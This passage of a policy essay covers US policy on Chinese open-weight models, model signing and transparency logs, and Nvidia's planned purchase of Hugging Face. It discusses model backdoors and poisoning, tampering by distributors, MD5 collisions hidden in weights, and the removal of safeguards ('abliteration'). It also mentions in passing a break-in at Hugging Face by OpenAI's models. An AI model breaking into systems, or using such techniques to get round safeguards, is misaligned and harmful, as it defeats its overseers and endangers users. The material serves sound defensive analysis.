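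The White House also considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. In practice, this would probably be a ban for most hosts, because nobody can yet prove that a large model has no backdoor. Microsoft might buy insurance and charge customers for it, but a repository that gives files away has no sales to cover the cost, so its sensible response would be to delete the models.

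As a gentler first step, Remler wants NIST to set testing standards for companies that host, distribute or sell access to these models, and wants the companies to publish the results before they offer a model. The standards would be voluntary at first, but he expects large customers to demand them and federal contracts to make them binding later, as happened with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information. At present, hosts promise very little. Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and its documentation now leaves it to customers to evaluate such models.

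### Kimi K3 and what followed

These ideas became urgent on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top on standard tests and cost far less to use than comparable American models. Officials in Washington accused the company of theft before it published the weights on 27 July. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said that Moonshot had obtained restricted chips and built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is much cheaper than training a model from scratch.

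Moonshot denied the charge. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, thought the dates made it unlikely that Fable 5 had contributed. Fable 5 was then very new, and the June export controls had led Anthropic to switch it off worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Lambert's objection weakens the charge about Fable 5 but does not rule out distillation from older American models.

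Officials had worried in 2025 about backdoors and security. After the accusation, others also began talking about stolen property. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, put sanctions and Entity List designations "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale. Theft might justify punishing Moonshot, but it would not make K3 any more dangerous to the companies that use it. The British and American testing bodies examined one danger directly and found K3's hacking abilities well below those of other leading models. Remler would reply that the gap doesn't matter if a model can already do harm.

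Restrictions seemed imminent. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) predicted on 24 July that the administration was certain to add Chinese companies to the Entity List. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban. Technology companies published an open letter defending open-weight models on the day the weights came out.

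Four months later the government had banned nothing. Its framework for reviewing powerful models, completed in August, relies on developers to volunteer their closed models before release and expressly exempts published open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. AsiaOne reported that, as of 20 November, officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. They were discussing whether to make American firms disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The plan was meant to discourage the use of those models without angering industry or Beijing. The two procurement measures were only proposals when they appeared in October.

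The government acted on chips instead. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule aims to stop Chinese firms from getting round export controls by renting chips in third countries, according to the BIS (2026) announcement. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all such access, according to people familiar with the company quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu's next large model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. These measures may delay the next Kimi model, but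 they don't affect the copies of K3 already on American servers.

### The replies

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) objects that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. Its example is Chinese electric cars, which American tariffs have kept out. It argues that American buyers have paid higher prices for a narrower choice while Chinese makers have advanced quickly everywhere else. Retaliation is a reasonable fear. When the Pentagon expanded its list in June 2026, China put ten American companies under export controls and gave the expansion as the reason, according to *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

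Brookings is less persuasive on security. It writes that supporters of restrictions offer "little to no supporting evidence", but CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models by August. The criticism would be fair if it were limited to sabotage. Brookings also argues that outsiders can examine open models more easily than closed ones. This is true of testing, and CAISI could run its experiments on DeepSeek because anyone can download the weights. But the argument doesn't extend to reading the weights to see what the model will do.

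Anthropic objects for a different reason, arguing that a ban on use by American businesses would not address the main threats. It mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression, which that government could do without publishing them. Anthropic also worries that criminals will use open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but a ban on business use is unlikely to stop them. It would rather keep chips from China, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

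Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models, and The Decoder cites the New York Times as reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on them. Anthropic says it has never called for a ban on open-weight models, but that doesn't rule out lobbying for lesser restrictions. Its argument is still a sound reply to anyone who expects a ban on business use to stop terrorists. It doesn't address Remler's concern, which is also about law-abiding companies, whose agents strangers can hijack and whose code may be full of security holes.

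*Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes that any capable model, whatever its origin, should have to pass tests for the risks of hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before it enters the American market. Chinese developers could hardly call this unfair, since China already screens models before public release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes a ban but argues against exempting open models from duties to reduce risk.

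Remler is closer to this position than the titles suggest. He also rejects a rushed ban and would treat any model that met his standards as safe, whether American or foreign. But he would add tests for hijacking resistance, backdoors and political slant, and would use sanctions and chip controls to hold Chinese developers back regardless of how their models scored. The case for excluding a model because of where it was made therefore depends on how much the tests can miss. If they could reliably find a backdoor, knowing the model's origin would add little to an assessment of its safety.

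Both sides also face the problem that published files are hard to recall. Once Moonshot had published K3, anyone could copy it to a private server, put it on a mirror or upload a modified version under another name. An order to Hugging Face would stop new downloads from its site but would not remove those copies. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes withdrawing a model from the market if later tests reveal a flaw, but withdrawing an open-weight model would also leave existing copies in circulation.

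A ban on hosting could still change what companies do. Most businesses rent access to a large model from a cloud provider, because running one with trillions of parameters takes expensive hardware. Those providers are few, easy to identify and keen to obey the law. Regulators could also use K3's licence, which requires any company that sells access to models and has yearly revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The government could forbid such agreements without having to track down copies of the model.

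Repositories are a worse place to enforce a ban. If Hugging Face removed K3, a developer could still get it from ModelScope or a stranger's mirror, but would lose the American copy as a convenient reference for checking the file. The model would be no safer, and the developer would have to trust a Chinese or unknown distributor as well as a Chinese maker.

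## The case for checking every file, whoever delivers it

Some security engineers would say that this developer doesn't need to trust the distributor at all. If Moonshot signed K3 before publishing it, she could download the model from a stranger's mirror, check the signature on her own computer, and delete the file if the check failed. In the position paper that lists eight points of attack between a model's source code and its consumer, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that makers should sign models before uploading them and that a public log should record every signature. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, goes further, claiming in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or hacked distributor altering a model.

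Moving to an American repository protects a user from a hostile government's orders. A signature does too, and it also protects her if someone breaks into the American repository. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models. Only users who held a signed record of a model's files could confirm this without relying on the company.

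### Hashes and signed lists

SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, written as 64 letters and digits. In *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, Willison shows a hash beginning dde98995 for a package he uploaded. Changing one byte of the package would give an unrelated hash.

Many different files share each hash, so the check is safe only if nobody can find two of them. The older function MD5 produces a 128-bit hash, so someone trying files at random would need about 2^64 attempts to find a matching pair. Flaws in MD5's arithmetic make it possible with far fewer attempts. Lohn cites a 2007 paper by Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger on chosen-prefix collisions, in which an attacker starts with two different files and adds a little computed junk to each so that MD5 reaches the same internal state in both. If she then adds the same data to both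 files, their hashes still match. A weights file is a convenient place for the junk because a few odd bytes among billions of numbers attract no notice.

This works only if the attacker prepares both files. Finding a second file to match one that Alibaba made honestly is much harder, even with MD5. The flaw therefore mainly helps a dishonest contributor, or a distributor working with one, and is less useful to a distributor acting alone. With SHA-256, a random search for any matching pair would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

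The user still needs the genuine hash, and a signature lets even an untrusted distributor deliver it. The maker keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The maker uses the private key to produce a signature for a particular file, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the file. A distributor can then deliver the file, the hash and the signature but cannot forge any of them.

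A large model consists of many files: weights in several pieces, settings, and a tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. If the maker signed each file separately, a distributor could combine genuine files from different versions. To prevent this, the maker signs a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. The user checks the signature on the manifest, hashes each file on her disk, and compares the results with the list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard format for this. The format keeps the signature in a separate file, so makers don't have to repackage their models.

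The manifest has to cover every file that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and other accompanying files when the maker has signed only the weights. Signing the whole bundle and checking it before use would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on open repositories.

### Tying a key to a maker

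A valid signature proves that the holder of some key approved the manifest, but the user still needs to know that the key belongs to Alibaba. Traditionally, makers kept one key for years and told people which one it was, but keys leak, people lose them, and users rarely look them up. PyPI once accepted signatures of this kind but dropped them because few developers used them and many signatures could not be verified.

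Sigstore, a free service for signing software, avoids long-lived keys. When an Alibaba engineer signs a release, her computer creates a new pair of keys, and she logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that links the public key to her account. She signs the manifest, and Sigstore's log records the signature. She never needs the private key again, so she doesn't have to store it where a thief could steal it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that does this for models with a single command.

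To check the result, the user has to enter the identity she expects and the provider that vouches for it. If she copied that identity from the model's page on Hugging Face, a dishonest distributor could have put its own account there. Alibaba's website or a record of who signed the previous version would be a better source.

### The public log

The log is there in case someone obtains a certificate in another person's name. This happened on the web in 2011, when hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites. The response was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which website owners can look for certificates they never requested. Meiklejohn and colleagues want the same for models. The log doesn't prevent false signatures, but it lets model makers see the ones made in their name.

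For this to work, the operator must be able to add entries but not change or remove them without being detected. The log therefore arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. In a log of eight entries, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring pairs of results to get four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root, so anyone who saved an earlier root can detect that the operator altered earlier entries.

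The operator can also use the tree to prove, with only a few hashes, that an entry is present. For entry 3, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The user hashes entry 3, combines it with these in turn, and should get the published root. Each extra hash doubles the number of entries the proof can cover, so a log of n entries needs about log₂(n) hashes. A log of a million entries needs 20, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, and at 32 bytes each they total 640 bytes. Willison's package was entry 148,798,240 in Sigstore's log, and a log of that size needs only 28 hashes.

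### When a distributor swaps one file

Suppose Alibaba publishes a version of Qwen as two weights files, a tokenizer and a settings file, with a signed manifest and a log entry. The distributor replaces the second weights file with a backdoored one. The user's software knows which Alibaba account to expect and insists on a log entry. The distributor can go further and further to hide the swap:

| What the distributor does | Which check fails |
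|---|---|
| Replaces the weights file | Its hash differs from the one in the manifest |
| Also writes the new hash into the manifest | Alibaba's signature no longer fits the manifest |
| Also signs the new manifest with its own key | The certificate names the wrong account |
| Obtains a certificate in Alibaba's name but keeps the signature out of the log | There is no proof that the log contains the entry |
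| Adds the signature to the log as well | None on the user's computer, but Alibaba can find an entry it did not make |

The last step would also expose an attack on a single victim. A distributor that wanted to send one ministry an altered copy of Qwen would have to leave a public record of that copy. But Alibaba has to be watching the log to notice it, and the ministry may have installed the file before anyone warns it.

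The distributor can also trick the user without forging anything. It can leave out the signature, which works if the user's software accepts unsigned files. Or it can deliver an older version that Alibaba signed and that has a known flaw. That version passes every check unless the user asks for a particular release or looks in the log for a newer one.

An attack in May 2026 came close to the case in the bottom row of the table, though it involved code packages instead of models. According to SLSA (2026), which publishes security grades for the systems that build software, the attackers stole a login token from the memory of a build machine and used it to sign through Sigstore. Malicious packages went out with valid signatures, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral. SLSA says the build system did not meet the isolation requirements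 of the grade that several reports had given it. That is a fair defence of the grade, but the signatures still did not protect the users who relied on them.

Proponents can point to an attack on Ultralytics, a Python project, in which investigators could trace the malicious activity because the project published signed records of its releases, as Martin-Jones explains in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, on snarky.ca, discusses a different project, where attackers uploaded malicious releases directly to PyPI. If that project had signed its earlier releases through its usual build service, users whose software had recorded this would have noticed that something was wrong.

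### Statements about training data

So far the user knows which file the maker approved, but not how the maker produced it. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that makers commit to their training data much as a log commits to its entries. The maker arranges all the training examples in a tree and publishes the root. If a photographer later asks whether the maker used her picture, the maker can prove whether the tree contains it, and additional cryptography keeps the other examples secret. In their tests, building a tree for 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and producing or checking a proof took tens of microseconds.

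These proofs have two limits. Changing one pixel of a picture changes its hash, so a proof of absence doesn't rule out a near copy. More seriously, a trainer could commit to a clean dataset and train on a poisoned one. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest ways to close it. A regulator could inspect the data in confidence, or secure hardware could certify the training run. The trainer could also publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. No zero-knowledge system was practical for large models when the paper was written.

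A bill of materials covers more components but offers less proof about them. For the review-sorting program in the first section, it would list the version of Qwen, the dataset from Kaggle, and the libraries, including NumPy. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software inventories, can also describe models. For training data, CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends listing each source with its exact version, its origin, its hash, how much of it the maker used, and how the maker processed it. The list is most useful after something has gone wrong. If a researcher finds that a dataset was poisoned, a company with good inventories can search them for affected products.

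But the inventory may be false. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif objects that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic verification. A maker can sign the inventory, but the signature proves only that the maker made the claims. CoSAI accepts this limit and leaves users to decide whose claims to believe, and to stop believing a maker who turns out to have lied. That should work fairly well for Google or Alibaba, which have reputations to lose, and badly for an anonymous account that uploads one retrained model and disappears. Signed inventories would help an honest Pentagon supplier comply with a ban on models derived from Qwen, but they wouldn't stop a dishonest one from leaving Qwen off the list.

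### How widely developers use the checks

Developers sign code much more often than they sign models. PyPI reports that 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation, a signed statement about where a package came from. More than 50,000 projects had set up trusted publishing, which lets an automated build service upload releases without a stored password. Trail of Bits, which helped build the feature, explains in *Attestations* (2024) that projects publishing this way with the standard tool get attestations by default.

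On Hugging Face, makers have long been able to sign their uploads with a key they manage themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of models. One of the two percentages counts uploads and the other counts models, but the gap suggests that people sign when it takes no effort. Meiklejohn and colleagues draw the same lesson and want repositories to make signing the default for uploads. They worked with Kaggle to add it there.

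Nvidia is the main exception among model publishers. According to CoSAI, it has signed every model released in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. But Nvidia signs just before publication, and CoSAI advises makers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could change the weights between training and signing.

Checking model files lags behind signing them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a platform that companies use to run models on their own servers. KServe does not verify the model files it downloads from a repository or cloud storage, so a company has to set up its own check. In July 2026, KServe's developers were still reviewing Kliukovkin's proposal to add a built-in check.

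The time needed to check files is a poor excuse for the delay in adopting checks. On a powerful server, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a 14-gigabyte model in under a second. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes. Signing added about half a second. Kliukovkin found that a separate check after downloading could add up to 53% to delivery time, but hashing the file as it arrived added less than 0.1%.

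The use of bills of materials is harder to measure, but some of the information they need is often missing. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. Only 19 of the model descriptions gave the version of the tool used for compression.

### A genuine file can still be harmful

Google (2025) writes that if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, signing at every step "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". This is true only in the sense that each user gets the file the maker intended. If Alibaba trained a backdoor into Qwen, or trained it in good faith on data that someone else had poisoned, the manifest, the certificate and the log entry would all still be valid. CoSAI is more careful, and tells makers to combine signing with rigorous testing because a signature guarantees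 neither performance nor fairness. Whether tests can find such a backdoor is a separate question.

The checks in this section therefore don't resolve Remler's objection to Chinese models. They don't address CAISI's findings about DeepSeek either, since a properly signed agent is just as easy to hijack. Proponents can reply that signatures make testing worthwhile. A laboratory's report on a model is useful to a bank only if the bank can confirm that it runs the files the laboratory tested, which it can do by comparing hashes. A signature also gives investigators a starting point, because a maker cannot easily deny having approved a file it signed.

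With ordinary software, a suspicious user can also compile the published source code herself and compare the result with the distributed file. Liu and Tsai report that volunteers can reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, byte for byte.

For a large model this is usually impossible. Repeating the training would cost about as much as the original run, and few makers publish all their data. Even with the money and the data, a second run would probably produce different weights. Chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences grow over weeks of training. The two models might behave almost identically, but their hashes would differ.

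### The copies people actually run

Many users run a quantized version of a model, with weights rounded to fewer digits so that it fits on an ordinary computer, instead of the file the maker signed. According to Hugging Face (2026), the individuals and small groups who make these versions steer a meaningful share of what typical users can run. Alibaba's signature does not cover their files. They can sign the files themselves, but as Liu and Tsai point out, an attacker can also put a valid signature on a backdoored version.

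Quantizing takes far less work than training, so an independent party could in principle repeat it and compare the results. Liu and Tsai found that none of the 198 repositories recorded everything needed to do so. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, and only a record of the software environment was missing. That record is needed because the same program can round differently on different processors.

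Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight compressed Qwen files. Using only the published descriptions, they matched one. After they worked out two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they matched seven on one type of processor and five on another. Fixing the compiler setting had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested for it. For recent releases, the problem is mostly poor record-keeping, which publishers could solve by adding a few lines to each file. But a successful rebuild shows only that the person who compressed the model did so honestly. It will also reproduce any backdoor in the original weights.

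### Who vouches for identities and runs the log

Signing moves trust away from the distributor, but the user still has to trust someone. With Sigstore, she relies on an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, to confirm who logged in, on Fulcio to issue certificates correctly, and on the operator of the log. Google and Microsoft are both American companies. A government that could order Hugging Face to swap a file could also order an identity provider to approve a false login, or to refuse service to developers in a country under sanctions. A Chinese ministry would therefore have similar reasons to object to Sigstore and to GitHub.

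Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that the repository could act as the identity provider, because makers already log in there to upload. Signing would then take almost no effort. But the distributor could also log in as Alibaba and reach the bottom row of the table without stealing anything, and only Alibaba's own monitoring of the log would reveal the swap.

The proponents' best answer is that an attacker now has to corrupt several organisations instead of one. The log's operator could show one version to a ministry and another to everybody else, but the two versions would have different roots, so the trick would fail as soon as the ministry compared its root with an outsider's. Users can also choose whom to trust. The OMS format works with Sigstore, but Maruseac and colleagues designed it to also accept certificates from a company's or government's own system. Lohn's simpler suggestion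 in 2021 was a list of critical resources with their hashes. A French ministry could publish such a list for the models it had examined, and French companies could then download those models from any country.

Signatures therefore also weaken a distributor's power to refuse service. If Hugging Face cut off a country, developers there could download from mirrors run by strangers and still check the files, though someone would have to pay for the mirrors. Signatures don't limit the distributor's other two powers, which are to watch its users and to influence what they find.

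## The case against any single owner of the main platform

Whoever owns a repository keeps those two powers, however carefully users check their files. Some people therefore object to any single owner of the main platform, whether American or Chinese, a company or a ministry. Nvidia's agreement in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face gave regulators an actual case to decide.

### Three objections to concentration

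One objection concerns competition between companies. In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), technology companies argue that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They also want customers to know that choosing a product will not leave them "locked into a single provider". Two or three rival repositories would meet this objection, even if all of them were in California.

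They would not satisfy a government that wants national self-reliance. The European Union calls this aim digital sovereignty, and Omran Sharaf, the Emirati official, called it strategic autonomy. In *英伟达抛千亿收购，中国会出手吗？*, a commentary for the Chinese news site Guancha, 赖 (2026) argues that control of Hugging Face is "no longer just a commercial matter" while China and the United States compete over AI. The usual remedy is a domestic repository, which still has a single owner, but a European ministry may prefer an owner subject to European courts.

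A third view is that no one should own the main platform. Debian, a version of Linux, already works roughly this way. Universities and companies around the world serve copies of the same signed packages, and a user who can't reach one mirror can use another. The open letter gives reasons for such a commons but doesn't propose one. Its signatories praise open-source software for creating "a shared foundation of knowledge" and warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Their warning is about models, but it also applies to a repository that delivers most of the world's open models.

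Microsoft led an open letter, dated 24 July 2026, to dissuade the US government from restricting open-weight models (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The 235 companies that signed it include Hugging Face, GitHub, Nvidia, and Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel. They also asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools.

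Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says he coauthored the letter. In Nvidia's announcement of the purchase, he summarized the letter as saying that open weights help keep AI leadership "distributed across companies, institutions and communities". Nvidia signed the agreement to buy Hugging Face 40 days after the date on the letter. The purchase is compatible with the letter, which calls for many model makers, because Nvidia promises to host them all. But if the deal closes, most developers will get those companies' models from a site that Nvidia owns.

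### What Nvidia is buying

Nvidia's price for Hugging Face is $12,930,300,000, apparently a joke about the company's namesake emoji, which is character number 129,303 in Unicode. About $11.9 billion will go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to a share scheme meant to keep employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). 赖 puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue of roughly $150 million, and concludes that Nvidia wants strategic control more than income. Morningstar's *Nvidia* also calls the deal immaterial to Nvidia's financial results.

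In 2025 Hugging Face reportedly refused a $500 million investment that would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder, because the founders wanted to stay independent (Nusca, 2026, *It's official*). A year later they agreed to a much larger deal, the sale of the whole company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that "the planets aligned" over the summer and that he hopes to reach 100 million users in the next few years.

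Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the site open. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted by Axios, estimates that seven companies provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue, and several are developing their own chips. If good models are cheap and plentiful, many smaller companies can run AI themselves and will need chips to do it. Nvidia therefore gains when anyone can download a model for free, including a Chinese one, and it gains more if the model runs best on Nvidia's chips.

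### What the pledges leave out

*NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), Inside the Suits' page tracking Nvidia's promises about the site, lists three from the company's filing with the American securities regulator. The platform will stay open, people can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose, and the site will keep supporting other companies' chips. Huang made a fourth promise outside the filing, that developers will not have to use Nvidia's chips. The filing puts the first three on record for investors but gives developers no contract to enforce.

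These promises mainly limit the power to refuse service. Critics are more concerned about rankings, default settings and usage data. Suppose a company that owns AMD chips wants to run a new model. It could still download the file, but the site would list versions tuned for Nvidia's chips first, and the sample code would assume them. Hugging Face's Transformers library would become faster on Nvidia's chips months before it did on AMD's. Nvidia would have kept all four promises, but the company would have a good reason to buy from Nvidia next time. Lai reports that developers fear something like this and expect AMD's and Intel's products to lose ground.

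Naveen Chhabra of the research firm Forrester told Axios that usage data would show Nvidia which models and datasets were gaining popularity "weeks before they hit mainstream tech news". He told SiliconANGLE that developers' habits would also help Nvidia decide what chips to design next. AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon all run models on the site, so the records could reveal a good deal about competitors' projects. Nvidia could address this by keeping the site's logs away from its chip business, but none of the four promises requires that.

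The best reply is that Nvidia would hurt itself by abusing the site. Michael Monaghan, an investor quoted by Axios, says that neutrality "retains the developers". Model makers can also easily publish elsewhere. That should deter Nvidia from anything blatant, such as removing AMD's models, but it would do less to deter a small change to the trending formula, which developers might never notice.

### The precedents of GitHub and Arm

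Microsoft's purchase of GitHub for $7.5 billion is the more reassuring precedent. Microsoft did not drive its competitors away. PyTorch, which began at Facebook, is still on GitHub, and developers send far more code there than before. American sanctions forced GitHub to restrict access from some countries, but they would have bound an independent American company too. Microsoft did bring its Azure cloud service into GitHub, and some people expect Nvidia to steer Hugging Face's users towards its DGX Cloud in the same way. On this evidence, Nvidia would probably keep Hugging Face open and make its own services the most convenient to use there.

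Critics' preferred precedent is Nvidia's failed $40 billion bid for Arm, which designs chips and licenses the designs to hundreds of competing companies. Opponents argued that Nvidia could stop Arm from treating these companies equally and could learn its competitors' secrets. The bid collapsed under pressure from regulators in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China. Both arguments apply to Hugging Face, because an owner could treat the companies that use the platform unequally and learn its competitors' secrets.

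But Arm's customers would have found it much harder to leave than Hugging Face's users would. A company that builds its chips on Arm's designs needs years to replace them, while a model maker can upload the same file to ModelScope in an afternoon. A biased owner of Hugging Face could therefore do less damage than a biased owner of Arm. This gives regulators a weaker reason to block the deal, though it doesn't weaken the case for attaching conditions.

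### Regulators in Washington and Beijing

The US Justice Department is examining Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Two people familiar with the inquiry told Reuters in October that officials were asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not what officials were asking, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

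The department was already investigating Nvidia. The inquiry, which began under President Biden, covers the company's deals, its stakes in other firms and whether it pressured chip buyers. Officials were also reportedly examining whether Nvidia had arranged a $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq to avoid a merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives but did not buy the company. Stan notes that France has its own antitrust investigation.

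Even a strict review by the Justice Department would address only one of the three objections. The department could demand equal treatment for AMD's chips, but a French ministry would still depend on a company that has to obey American law. The department would also have little reason to ask whether the platform should have an owner at all, since Hugging Face was already a private company before Nvidia made its offer.

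赖 writes that Chinese developers made about 41% of the models on Hugging Face, which makes the site an important route to foreign users. An American buyer could in theory make those models harder to find, download or run. 赖 says Chinese regulators would be fully justified in questioning the purchase, and points to a Chinese rule that lets them demand a merger filing if there is evidence that a deal may restrict competition.

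When Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, for about $6.9 billion in 2020, China's market regulator barred the merged company from forcing Chinese customers to buy products together or imposing unreasonable terms on them. In 2024, the regulator opened an investigation into Nvidia over the deal. Similar conditions on Hugging Face might require equal treatment for Chinese models. 赖 does not mention any action by Beijing, but Nvidia would find it hard to ignore a Chinese ruling if it wants to do business in China.

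Nvidia needs the US government's permission to export advanced chips, which makes it easier for Washington to pressure than an independent Hugging Face would be. Nvidia also has a financial interest in the dispute over Chinese models. Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* reports that Nvidia warned investors in a filing that government restrictions on those models could materially harm Hugging Face's business.

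### Huang's resignation and return

On 11 November 2026 Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation as chief executive and director. The filing gave no reason. In a later statement, Nvidia referred to reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, and said that independent directors were investigating.

Delangue responded to Huang's departure from Nvidia by reaffirming Hugging Face's commitment to open-source AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang had actively defended open models, and his departure left Nvidia's strategy uncertain. Inside the Suits pointed out that the three promises in the filing still stood because the company had made them. The promise not to require Nvidia's chips had come from Huang, who had since left.

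Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, shortly after rejecting his offer to return, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia board unanimously reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). Nvidia said the board had consulted senior US government officials and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. The investigation continues, and a new committee of independent directors oversees national security and export controls.

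On 4 December EconoTimes reported that the purchase was still due to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved it. Delangue said the changes at Nvidia had not derailed the plan. The episode still gives opponents of concentration some evidence, since Huang's most specific promise about the site was in doubt for 12 days. For a government that wants self-reliance, the board's consultation may matter more, because the US government had a say in who would run the site's future owner while the French and Chinese governments apparently did not.

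### Who decides what the site hosts

An owner also decides which models to remove. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. The method comes from work published in 2024 by Andrew Arditi and his colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part makes the model much more willing to answer.

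Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or write malicious code. In early October the company took down a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. It left up another stripped version from the same uploader, and models that other people openly market for attacks. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated them differently.

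It is hard to say where to draw the line on models whose safeguards have been removed. Someone who removes them isn't necessarily designing a model for crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, says the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes that from mass distribution. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

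The risk is real enough for the decision to matter. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards.

For now, Hugging Face's staff decide what to remove from the largest model repository in the world, and they don't always explain their decisions. If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, the staff would answer to a company that sells to large businesses and needs export licences, so they might well remove more. They could also use the same power to remove a Chinese model that the US government disliked.

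If several repositories competed, a model that one rejected could be uploaded to another. A commons with many mirrors would make removal harder still, because no single operator could delete every copy. Weidmann might welcome that. Woodward wants "some conversations with the likes of Hugging Face", but a network of volunteer mirrors would have no central operator for him to approach.

### The case for one well-funded owner

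Security is the strongest argument for the purchase. Nvidia says its infrastructure and engineering can make the platform safer and more reliable. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Axios that Hugging Face "likely needs deeper pockets to scale", and even 赖 accepts that Nvidia could bring better security. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models makes the offer more attractive.

Size helps with security because many security costs are fixed. A team that watches for intruders day and night costs about as much for a site with one million users as for one with 18 million. Small projects such as OpenSSL, with its handful of volunteers, often have no such team.

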